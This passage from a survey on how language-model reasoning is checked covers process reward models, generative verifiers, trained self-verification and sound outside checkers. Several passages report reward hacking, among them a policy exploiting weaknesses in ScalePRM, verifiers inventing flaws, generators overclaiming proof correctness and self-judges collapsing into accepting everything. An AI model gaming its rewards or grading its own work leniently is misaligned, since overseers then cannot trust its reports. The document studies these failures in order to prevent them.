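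With the same amount of computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and step-by-step sampling produced 200,000. Luo and colleagues trained a process reward model on a random 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM labels. They report that it raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH500 from 51% to 69.4%, but most of this gain came from voting. A plain vote over 64 solutions reached 67.2%, and weighting the votes by the model's scores added 2.2 points. Scores from a model trained on PRM800K added 0.4 points, and scores from one trained on Math-Shepherd's data added nothing.

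Luo and colleagues also compared ways to train on the sampled labels. A model trained on soft labels judged 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels and 64.2% for one trained to compare pairs of steps. Pairwise training was by far the best method for GRACE, so its advantage seems to depend on the task or on how the researchers made the pairs.

### What the Qwen team learned

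Alibaba's Qwen team followed Math-Shepherd's recipe on a large scale and got disappointing results, which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources and tested each version on best-of-8, averaged over seven sets of problems, and on ProcessBench. In ProcessBench, the model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on wrong solutions and on correct ones, so a model that accepts everything scores zero.

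| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Sampled (the team's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judged by a model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The model-judged labels came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which judged each step of the same 860,000 solutions. Human labels gave by far the best results on ProcessBench with the least data, and their advantage was largest on hard problems. On GSM8K, the model trained on the team's sampled labels had a higher F1 score than the one trained on human labels, 74.0 against 68.2. On the olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, it scored 19.8, while the model trained on human labels scored 44.3.

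Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the problem with sampled labels to how they are defined. A sampled label predicts whether a particular model will reach the correct answer from a given step, not whether the step itself is correct. This prediction can help a search avoid dead ends, but it is less suitable for finding mistakes.

To fix this, the team kept a solution only if the sampled labels and the judging model placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the solutions passed this filter. A process reward model trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the model-judged labels.

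After filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones, the reverse of Luo and colleagues' result. The Qwen team explains that a soft label below 1 trains the model to treat a correct step as partly wrong, and that eight continuations give only a rough estimate. Before filtering there was little difference, perhaps because noise hid it. Requiring more than one successful continuation for a hard label of 1 made the results worse.

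None of the four models in the table matched majority voting, which scored 66.2% on best-of-8, and the model with the best F1 score did worse on best-of-8 than two of the others. Best-of-N checks only final answers, so a discriminator gets credit for choosing a solution with faulty reasoning if the answer happens to be right, and may lose credit for correctly rejecting it. When the researchers read solutions with right answers, they found that a substantial share had faulty reasoning, and that this share grew with the difficulty of the problem.

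Most process reward models were poor at catching wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer. On such solutions in ProcessBench, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error 3.8% of the time, and the one trained on PRM800K found it 38.2% of the time. Four of the publicly available models gave the final step their lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these models were working rather like outcome reward models.

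The best way to combine step scores also depended on the labels. The last score worked best for models trained on sampled labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for models trained on human or model-judged labels. Suppose a correct solution to a hard problem has predicted chances of success of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 after its three steps, rising as it gets past the difficult parts. The last score already reflects the earlier steps and puts the solution at 90% likely to be right, but the product is only 0.09 and the minimum 0.2.

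The process reward models that the team trained on filtered data scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. The smaller one also beat majority voting on all seven sets of problems, though by only 1.4 points on average. OpenAI's o1-mini, a thinking model given only a prompt, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench. Unlike the process reward models, it had the advantage of working through a step before judging it.

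### Verifiers that reason before judging

A generative verifier gives a trained discriminator the same advantage. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, introduced a version called GenRM, which writes an analysis of a solution and then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes". Because a single analysis may contain mistakes, the system samples 32 of them and averages the probabilities:

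*r* = (1/*K*) Σᵢ *P*("Yes" | problem, solution, analysis *i*), with *K* = 32.

In one of the paper's examples, Tim buys a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at a 20% discount. The solution prices the bundle at $8 because it overlooks the word "each". An ordinary discriminator gave the solution a score of 0.999. GenRM worked out that the bundle costs $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

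GenRM learns from written analyses. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues had a model write them and kept those that ended in the right verdict. With only two possible verdicts, a bad analysis would pass this filter by chance half the time. They therefore gave the writing model a reference solution, which made real errors easier to find, and removed it before training. They also trained GenRM to write correct solutions, expecting that learning to solve problems and learning to check solutions would each improve the other.

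Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73% to 93.4% when a 9-billion-parameter GenRM chose among its solutions. A verifier trained only on grade-school problems also raised accuracy on MATH from 28% to 44.6%, though it was less confident there. On one MATH solution with an algebra slip, it found the error but still gave an average score of 0.438, while the ordinary discriminator gave 0.827.

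GenRM judges whole solutions. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to individual steps with a system called ThinkPRM. They first prompted thinking models to check each step, but found them unreliable. Changing a few words in the prompt could move the F1 score by 3 to 4 points. Some models solved the problem instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

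A little training fixed most of this. The researchers had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open thinking model, write checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 checks that had the right format, were not too long and matched the human label on every step, covering about 8,000 labels in total. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them took four and a half hours on a single processor.

For comparison, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues trained an ordinary process reward model on all 712,000 of their PRM800K labels, using the same base model as ThinkPRM. ThinkPRM used about 1% of the labels and beat it by up to 8 F1 points on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. Although ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, it was also 8% better than the ordinary model on a set of physics questions and 4.5% better on programming problems.

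ThinkPRM could learn from only 8,000 labels because its base model could already reason. Training mainly taught it to finish its checks and report them properly. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 F1 points, which would be hard to explain if it had learned all its mathematics from 1,000 examples. ThinkPRM needs fewer labels for training than an ordinary process reward model, but more computation in use. It typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to check a solution, whereas an ordinary process reward model only has to read it. Users can make ThinkPRM more accurate by letting it think for longer.

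### Labels without known answers

ThinkPRM still relies on human labels to decide which checks to keep, and sampled labels require a known final answer. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) use neither human labels nor known answers. They had a 14-billion-parameter model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. For each solution, the training data included one written check whose verdicts matched the majority on every step.

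A process reward model trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench. With only one check per solution it scored 63.9, so the extra checks added 3.6 points. When the researchers gave the checking model the right answer, the reward model scored 66.4. They explain that the checking model focused on the outcome, so it approved faulty steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejected sound steps in those that did not.

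Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels. The majority verdict of the 16 checks agreed with their labels on 89% of steps, and single checks agreed on 76%. If the checks had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have agreed on about 98%, so the checks must often make the same mistakes.

ScalePRM's result is good for a method that doesn't need known answers, but the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model, half the size, had scored six points higher (73.5) on the same test eleven months earlier. The Qwen model relied on known answers as well as a judging model. The two projects also used different problems and base models, so the gap doesn't show how much the known answers helped.

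Training ScalePRM to explain its verdicts made it a better source of rewards but lowered its ProcessBench score to 65.7, which seems to contradict the case for generative verifiers. Rahman and colleagues used the version with explanations to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, and the trained model averaged 47.4% on six sets of mathematics problems. The average was 44.1% with rewards from the version without explanations and 43.9% with rewards for matching known answers. The researchers also had to stop the model from exploiting weaknesses in ScalePRM to earn rewards during training.

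Proofs have no final answer to compare, so sampling continuations cannot produce labels for their steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a discriminator that reads proofs in ordinary language. Outside mathematics, a step may need evidence as well as valid logic. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a generative process reward model for systems that look up documents as they reason, where each step must follow logically and be supported by the passages the system found.

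## The view that checking should be trained into the reasoner

On this view, developers should train the generator itself to check its work. A model that does this well can find a mistake and revise before it answers, without a second model at run time. Training can reward the model for judging its own work correctly, and so build checking ability that prompting can't bring out because the model doesn't yet have it.

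Supporters also argue that a separate discriminator suits a generator less well once further training has changed how the generator writes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model they had trained on mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a vote over 16 solutions per problem scored 52.0%, while using an outside 8-billion-parameter process reward model scored 46.3% with best-of-N and 42.7% with beam search. A model that learns to check its own latest solutions avoids this mismatch.

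### How answer-only rewards led to checking

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning. The model samples several responses to a prompt, each response gets a reward, and training makes the tokens in the better responses more probable. Nobody has to write example responses for the model to imitate. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.

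A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the others for the same problem. It turns the reward *r*ᵢ into an advantage,

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

If two of eight solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right solutions, including any passage where the model checked a step.

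A reward for right answers does not depend on whether the model checks its work. DeepSeek relied mainly on such rewards to train R1, having given up on process reward models. Even so, phrases such as "wait, let me check" became common in thinking models, starting with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. This is probably because solutions in which the model catches a mistake end correctly more often, so training also reinforces the words that begin the check.

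*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect in tiny models that multiply whole numbers. A model with 4 million parameters could check each step or skip the check. Answer-only training made checks frequent at a sampling temperature of 1.25, especially for long numbers, but checks remained rare at a temperature of 1. The researchers conclude that training encourages checking when the model explores enough for another attempt to succeed.

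A model that checks its work often can still check it badly. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) asked a 7-billion-parameter model trained with answer-only rewards for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The model proposed 222, wrote "Let's verify", confirmed that 222 is divisible by 2 and 3, and concluded that it is a multiple of 30. It did not check divisibility by 5, and the correct answer is 2220.

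Models trained this way also seem to accept nearly all their own solutions. Liu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 55.3% of MATH500 and graded 54.1% of its solutions correctly. On the 2024 AIME, it solved 2.1% and graded 5.0% correctly. A model that accepted every solution would produce about the same figures, because it would grade only its correct solutions correctly.

Some models learn their checking phrases directly from the training data. *S²R* (2025) describes training examples in which a wrong answer is followed by "Wait, let me recheck my solution" and a written check. GPT-4 wrote the checks, and the researchers discarded any that reached the wrong verdict. With 3,100 training examples, *S²R* raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 51.0% to 81.6%. The same base model reached 80.2% after training on an equal amount of long reasoning from a thinking model,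 so the explicit checks may account for little of the gain.

### Rewarding the verdict as well as the answer

A direct remedy is to reward the model for checking correctly as well as for solving correctly. *Trust, But Verify* describes a method for this called RISE. The model solves a problem, then grades its own solution under a new prompt. It earns a reward if its grade matches the one from a program that has the answer key. Solving and grading both contribute to the same training update.

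RISE raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy at grading its own solutions from 26.8% to 74.5% over five sets of problems. But the model got most of the problems wrong, so it could have scored about 76% by rejecting every solution. The result on MATH500 is better evidence of real checking, because 54.6% of the solutions were right and the model graded 75.9% correctly. The model's average accuracy at solving problems barely changed, from 24.0% to 24.4%, while the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 41.7% to 42.9%.

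Zhang and colleagues used a similar method but changed the reward to discourage the model from giving every solution the same verdict. As a model improves, most of its solutions are right, so accepting everything becomes an easy way to get rewards. If *G*꜀ of the *G* solutions to a problem are right and *G*ᵢ are wrong, the reward is 2*G*ᵢ/*G* for accepting a right solution and 2*G*꜀/*G* for rejecting a wrong one. With six right solutions out of eight, accepting a right one gets 0.5 and rejecting a wrong one gets 1.5. Accepting everything and rejecting everything then both average 0.375 per solution, while judging every solution correctly averages 0.75. The training for checking uses only solutions from recent training steps, so the model learns to find the mistakes it currently makes.

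At run time, the model solves a problem several times and checks each solution. Each solution's vote has a weight of 1 + *αs*, where *s* is the probability of "Yes" when the model is asked whether the solution is correct. Setting *α* to zero gives an ordinary vote. The percentages of problems solved were:

| | 7B, MATH500 | 7B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, MATH500 | 1.5B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to solve, one solution | 81.4 | 19.7 | 87.0 | 37.7 |
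| Trained to solve and check, one solution | 83.6 | 20.0 | 87.0 | 43.0 |
| Same model, vote over 16 | 86.0 | 23.7 | 91.0 | 52.0 |
| Same model, weighted vote over 16 | 87.2 | 26.7 | 93.6 | 57.7 |

The smaller model did better because it started from a version of DeepSeek-R1 and could write longer chains of thought. Checking a solution took 24% to 35% as many tokens as writing one, so the weighted vote adds fairly little computation.

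Some of the improvement depends on *α*. The smaller model scored 93.6% on MATH500 with *α* = 0.1 but only 91.0% with *α* = 1, the same as an ordinary vote. Its verdicts on its own AIME solutions were right 56.7% of the time, about what it would have scored by rejecting them all. The weighted vote may still help because it uses the probability of "Yes", which contains more information than a yes-or-no verdict.

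### Whether training one skill improves the other

Training both skills together makes it hard to tell how each affects the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained some models only to solve problems and others only to judge their own solutions. The judging models trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that always giving the same verdict would bring no advantage. Both groups trained for 1,000 steps.

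| Model | Trained to | Problems solved (%) | Tokens per solution | Correct verdicts on another model's solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | solve | 20.2 | 1,604 | 46.0 |
| 1.5B | check | 21.7 | 1,227 | 62.3 |
| 3B | solve | 28.5 | 3,273 | 55.2 |
| 3B | check | 29.5 | 1,936 | 65.7 |
| 7B | solve | 38.9 | 4,458 | 68.8 |
| 7B | check | 38.4 | 1,152 | 69.5 |

Models trained only to check were about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, and they wrote much shorter solutions. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to check improves solving, but learning to solve does not improve checking. The second claim holds only for the two smaller models. Training to solve left the smallest model's verdicts almost unchanged and worsened the 3-billion-parameter model's from 59.8% to 55.2%, but it improved the largest model's from 64.5% to 68.8%, nearly as much as training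 to check did.

As for the first claim, training to solve had not helped the smallest model much, so training to check needed only a small gain to match it. On MATH500, a vote among this model's solutions scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to check. Practice at checking may also include practice at solving, since *S²R* reports that most models tended to solve a problem again even when told to check a solution without re-solving the problem.

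Chen and colleagues also tested whether models could recover from mistakes. They had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked models to continue the solutions. The model trained to check reached the right answer much more often than the untrained model, while training to solve helped only slightly. This suggests that the shorter solutions still contain useful checks.

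Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best overall, raising average accuracy to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes. Combining both tasks in every training step, as Zhang and colleagues do, gave 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%. Chen and colleagues tested only mathematics, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: learning to check proofs

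Proofs can't be checked against an answer key, so training a model to write them requires another source of rewards. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade proofs, used its grades as rewards to train a proof generator, and taught the generator to grade its own proofs by the same standard.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws and gives one of three scores. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or serious gap gets 0. The researchers collected 17,503 problems from a mathematics contest website, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of them. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, the verifier earns

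*R*_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,

provided that its response has the right format. Giving 0.5 to a worthless proof therefore earns 0.5, and giving it 1 earns nothing.

This reward has a loophole. A verifier can give a flawed proof the right score but justify it with a flaw that does not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. Experts graded a set of analyses to provide its training data. The first verifier's reward then became

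*R*_V = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta,

so an invented flaw now lowers the reward even when the score is right. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier measured this improvement itself, so some of it could come from the verifier learning to satisfy the meta-verifier.

The next problem was the generator's judgment of its own work. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even if the verifier could easily find a flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded both the proof and the assessment:

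*R* = *R*_format × (0.76 *R*_Y + 0.24 *R*_Z).

*R*_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. *R*_Z is the accuracy of the generator's self-score, measured by the same formula as *R*_score, multiplied by the quality of its self-analysis. If the format is correct and the analysis is sound whenever the self-score is right, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-score | Reward |
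|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that cannot prove the theorem gets more reward for admitting it than for falsely claiming success. It can get much more by fixing the flaws it finds before it finishes, and the prompt includes an instruction to do so. However, it does not need much confidence to benefit from claiming success. If a proof is either correct or worthless, and the quality of the analysis is the same in either case, claiming that the proof is correct gives a higher expected reward whenever the probability that it is correct is above one half.

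As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. At first, experts labelled these examples with help from the verifier's analyses. Later, an automatic procedure ran many analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported flaw several times. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no reported flaw was confirmed. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human labelling completely.

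The final model both writes and checks proofs. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues ran a large search:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times.
2. The search keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight analyses, preferring those that report flaws.
3. The model writes a revised proof for each pair, up to 512 in all, and these join the pool.
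4. The process repeats until a proof passes all 64 of its checks, or for at most 16 rounds.

The first round alone takes 4,096 analyses. In effect, the search applies the any-objection rule with 64 checks per proof.

Expert graders found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It also solved four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and got partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof.

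These results show that a model trained this way can guide a successful search, but not how much the training contributed. Huang and Yang's pipeline had also solved five of the six IMO problems, using different models and only prompting. A test on 31 problems that countries had proposed for the 2024 IMO gives better evidence. Proofs improved as the model had more chances to revise them, and the ones it scored highest were much better than its average proof. However, DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and it may have missed some of the same errors as the generator.

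### When a self-judge accepts everything

DeepSeekMath-V2 used a separate verifier to reward the generator during training. If the generator sets its own rewards, it can increase them just by grading its own work more leniently. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) call the result "always-yes collapse" in *Soft-SVeRL*.

Dash and colleagues studied instruction following instead of mathematics. A prompt might ask for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris without using the word "travel". A model turns the prompt into a checklist, a judge decides whether the response meets each item, and the reward is the share of items met. They evaluated the trained model on IFEval, a test whose instructions a program can check exactly. When a 7-billion-parameter model served as both generator and judge, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps.

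They identify two causes. First, the judge and the generator share the same biases, so the judge is most likely to be overconfident about the responses that the generator tends to write. Second, the two share the same parameters, so an update can raise the reward either by improving the responses or by making "Yes" more likely for responses that have not improved, and training does not favor the first kind of update.

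Dash and colleagues combined several remedies:

- The model judges each item several times, which reduces the effect of a single mistaken verdict.
- It also trains as a judge on examples with known labels, which anchor its idea of a correct response.
- Its recent responses become further examples for the judge, but only when the repeated verdicts mostly agree. An item counts as met if at least 75% of the verdicts are "Yes" and as unmet if no more than 37.5% are.
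- A penalty lowers the probability of "Yes" on disputed items in responses that did not pass the whole checklist.

With labelled examples, three verdicts per item and a fairly strong penalty, the model scored 74.8% after 100 steps. Weakening the penalty raised the score to 75.6%, apparently because the stronger penalty had also discouraged correct approvals. Adding recent responses raised it to 76.3%, and using eight verdicts per item raised it to 77.0%. These remedies prevented the collapse during the short test, but the gain was only three points.

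An independent judge worked considerably better. Training with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge raised IFEval to 82.4% after 200 steps. With a fixed copy of the starting model as the judge, which could not become more lenient, the score was 73.8%. The comparison is rough because the runs had different lengths, but it suggests that preventing collapse is not enough if the model can learn little from the judge.

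An answer key prevents this collapse in mathematics, because accepting a wrong solution earns nothing, but a milder version can still occur. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write its solution and verdict in a single response. A right answer with a right verdict earns 1, a right answer with a wrong verdict earns 0.5, a wrong answer that the model judges wrong earns 0.25, and anything else earns 0.

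Early in training, the model judged nearly all its solutions correct. The reward for its verdicts still rose because more of its solutions were right, an effect Pan and colleagues call free-riding. Once the solutions stopped improving quickly, the model could increase this reward only by recognising its mistakes, and its verdicts began to improve faster than its answers.

The reward helps explain the delay. Rejecting a correct solution lowers the reward by 0.5, while rejecting a wrong one raises it by only 0.25, so rejecting raises the expected reward only if the chance that the solution is wrong exceeds two thirds. If half the solutions are correct, a model that accepts everything gets an average reward of 0.5 and one with perfect judgment gets 0.625, so the incentive to learn to check is fairly small.

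Reinforcement learning usually penalizes a model for moving away from a fixed earlier version of itself, called the reference model. Pan and colleagues also changed this step, replacing the reference with the current model every four passes through the data, which let the rewards keep rising. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 71.1% to 73.7% and its accuracy at solving problems from 42.6% to 44.1%. RISE reached 69.2% and 42.9% with the same base model and training problems. FABSVer took 244 hours of processor time, compared with 384 for RISE, because it does not need a separate response for each check.

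### How accurate a self-check has to be

A self-check does not have to be very accurate to help. Yu and colleagues prove this for a simplified problem in which the model checks each step and, if it rejects the step, samples another until it accepts one. Let *μ* be the chance that a new step is right, *e*₋ the share of right steps that the model rejects, and *e*₊ the share of wrong steps that it accepts. The chance that an accepted step is right is

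*μ*(1 − *e*₋) / [*μ*(1 − *e*₋) + (1 − *μ*)*e*₊].

Without checking, the chance is *μ*. If *μ* is strictly between 0 and 1, checking does better exactly when

*e*₋ + *e*₊ < 1,

which means that the model accepts right steps more often than wrong ones. If the sum is 1, checking changes nothing. A model that accepts everything is in this position, since its *e*₋ is 0 and its *e*₊ is 1.

Suppose a new step is right 80% of the time, and the model accepts 90% of right steps and 50% of wrong ones. An accepted step is then right 88% of the time. In a ten-step solution, a check that misses half the errors therefore still raises the chance that every step is right from 11% to 27%.

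The two kinds of mistake have different effects. In this example, the model needs about 12 attempts on average to complete ten steps. A stricter check that accepted only 50% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones would raise the chance of success to 61%, but the model would need about 24 attempts.

The proof assumes unlimited attempts, each with the same chance of being right. In practice, a rejected step may mean that the model does not understand the problem, in which case its next attempt is also likely to fail. Yu and colleagues show that the limit on wrongly rejected steps is then stricter. The theorem also compares checking with a single unchecked solution, so it does not show that checking is a better use of computation than voting.

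Yu and colleagues tested this idea on multiplication and Sudoku with models of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. Checking and retrying generally helped the two larger models, as long as they did not reject too many correct steps. Letting the model return to earlier steps helped further in Sudoku but not in multiplication. A wrong Sudoku grid is often easier to spot than a wrong intermediate sum because it breaks a visible rule.

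Reinforcement learning then made the multiplication models more accurate without making them better judges overall. They rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues explain that training allows only a limited number of attempts, so rejecting correct steps is especially harmful, and that a model can become more lenient by changing only a few parameters. Accuracy rose for number lengths used in training but hardly changed for longer numbers.

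## The view that only a sound outside checker can be relied on

Every discriminator described so far can accept a wrong solution. Supporters of a stricter standard want a checker that never does, such as a calculator, a plan validator or a proof checker. A language model can still propose solutions, because a bad proposal does no harm if the checker rejects it. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) calls this arrangement LLM-Modulo. According to the best-of-N formula that Agrawal and colleagues derived, accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples grows if the discriminator never accepts a wrong solution and some samples are right.

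Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, dispute the idea that a model should find checking a solution easier than producing one. Checking is easier for many algorithms. In graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, a program can check a colouring by looking at each connection once, while finding one may take a long search. Stechly and colleagues suspect that a language model instead does something closer to retrieving approximate matches from its training text. If so, a task that is easy for an algorithm may not be easy for the model, and whatever made the model write a wrong solution may also make it approve that solution.

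### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four tasks: the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. Mystery Blocksworld has the same problems as Blocksworld but gives the actions unrelated names, such as "succumb", so common sense about blocks doesn't help.

In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 proposed a solution and judged it under a separate prompt. If it found a fault, it tried again with all its earlier attempts and critiques in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced the judge with a sound checker, which either reported only that a solution was wrong or also named the first error. In the simplest version, GPT-4 got no feedback. It answered the same question 15 or 25 times, and the checker picked out a correct answer if there was one. The percentages of problems solved were:

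| | One attempt | Self-critique | Checker, verdict only | Checker, first error | Checker, 15 guesses | Checker, 25 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on every task except Blocksworld. To find out why, Stechly and colleagues tested separately whether GPT-4 could judge a solution, explain its faults, and use an explanation to improve the solution.

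GPT-4 judged badly, often by rejecting correct solutions. It rejected 95.8% of correct colourings and 97.1% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, so the loop discarded good answers and ended with worse ones when it ran out of rounds. In the Game of 24, it rejected 20.7% of correct answers and accepted 10.4% of wrong ones. If only 5% of guesses are right, about 71% of the answers accepted at these rates are wrong. GPT-4 correctly judged 95.5% of random expressions but only 71% of the expressions it had written itself, which is the most direct evidence here that a model's checking shares the weaknesses of its solving.

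GPT-4's explanations were also unreliable. In about half of 500 critiques of colourings, it referred to connections that did not exist. In the Game of 24, it sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still rejected it.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters, and that most of the improvement comes from making many guesses and using a sound checker. Their results support this on three tasks but not on Blocksworld, where feedback that named the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% reached with 25 separate guesses.

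A sound checker also cannot help if the model never produces a correct answer. If GPT-4 had a 5% chance of solving any Game of 24 problem with each guess, 25 independent guesses would solve 72% of the problems. It actually solved 42%, so it must have had almost no chance on some of them. With 150 guesses per problem, GPT-4 and the checker solved 70%, close to the 74% that Yao and colleagues reported for Tree of Thoughts at about the same cost.

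### Better prompts and newer models

A better prompt nearly closed the gap with a sound checker on one task. When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step before judging, it gave the right verdict on 98.8% of Game of 24 expressions, and the self-critique loop solved 32% of problems instead of 3%. The same change did little for the other tasks. The solve rate fell from 2% to 0% on graph colouring and from 55% to 53% on Blocksworld, and rose from 0% to 5% on Mystery Blocksworld.

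Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results on Blocksworld with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their prompt contains the rules of the task and tells the model to take each action in turn, check whether its preconditions hold and write out the resulting state. The percentages of problems solved were:

| | No critique | Self-critique | Self-critique, five votes | Sound checker |
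|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.8 | 37.3 |

The instructions produced most of this gain. On problems with three to seven blocks, first attempts solved about 56%, and self-critique raised this to 79.5%. That figure fell to 74.4% when Bohnet and colleagues removed the rules of the task from the instructions, to 64.0% when they also removed the three-part procedure, and to 57.5% when they also stopped telling the model to verify each action. Prompting cannot fully explain the difference from GPT-4, because step-by-step checking did not help GPT-4 on Blocksworld.

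A sound checker still did clearly better on these larger problems, solving 92.7% of them. Self-critique most often failed by accepting a wrong plan, the failure that most worries supporters of sound checkers.

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which is a thinking model, unlike GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Alone, it solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems but only 23.6% of 110 harder ones that needed at least 20 steps. With feedback from a sound checker, it solved 98.2% of the harder set within seven rounds. On a set of travel-planning problems, the checker raised its accuracy from 10% to 65%. A checker can also make a cheap model competitive. On a calendar-scheduling test, GPT-4o-mini with a checker solved 97% for $2.48, while o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70.

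Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview wrote complete plans for 54 of 100 problems that had no solution. A plan validator would reject all of these plans, but it would not reveal that no valid plan exists. Their experiment does not repeat the comparison between self-critique and a sound checker, because they did not have o1 critique its own plans.

The newest models need less help with planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new tasks based on a planning competition, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools, the best specialised planning program solved 234, and GPT-5 solved 205. These results largely refute the claim that language models cannot plan, but there is still a case for checking their plans. Gemini gave no valid plan for the other 115 tasks, and Corrêa and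 colleagues ran every plan through a validator because the models do not guarantee that their plans are valid.

### Allowing only valid steps

A plan validator checks a finished plan, but a program can also check single reasoning steps if the model states them in formal logic. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) introduced LogicGuide, which stops the model from writing an invalid step.

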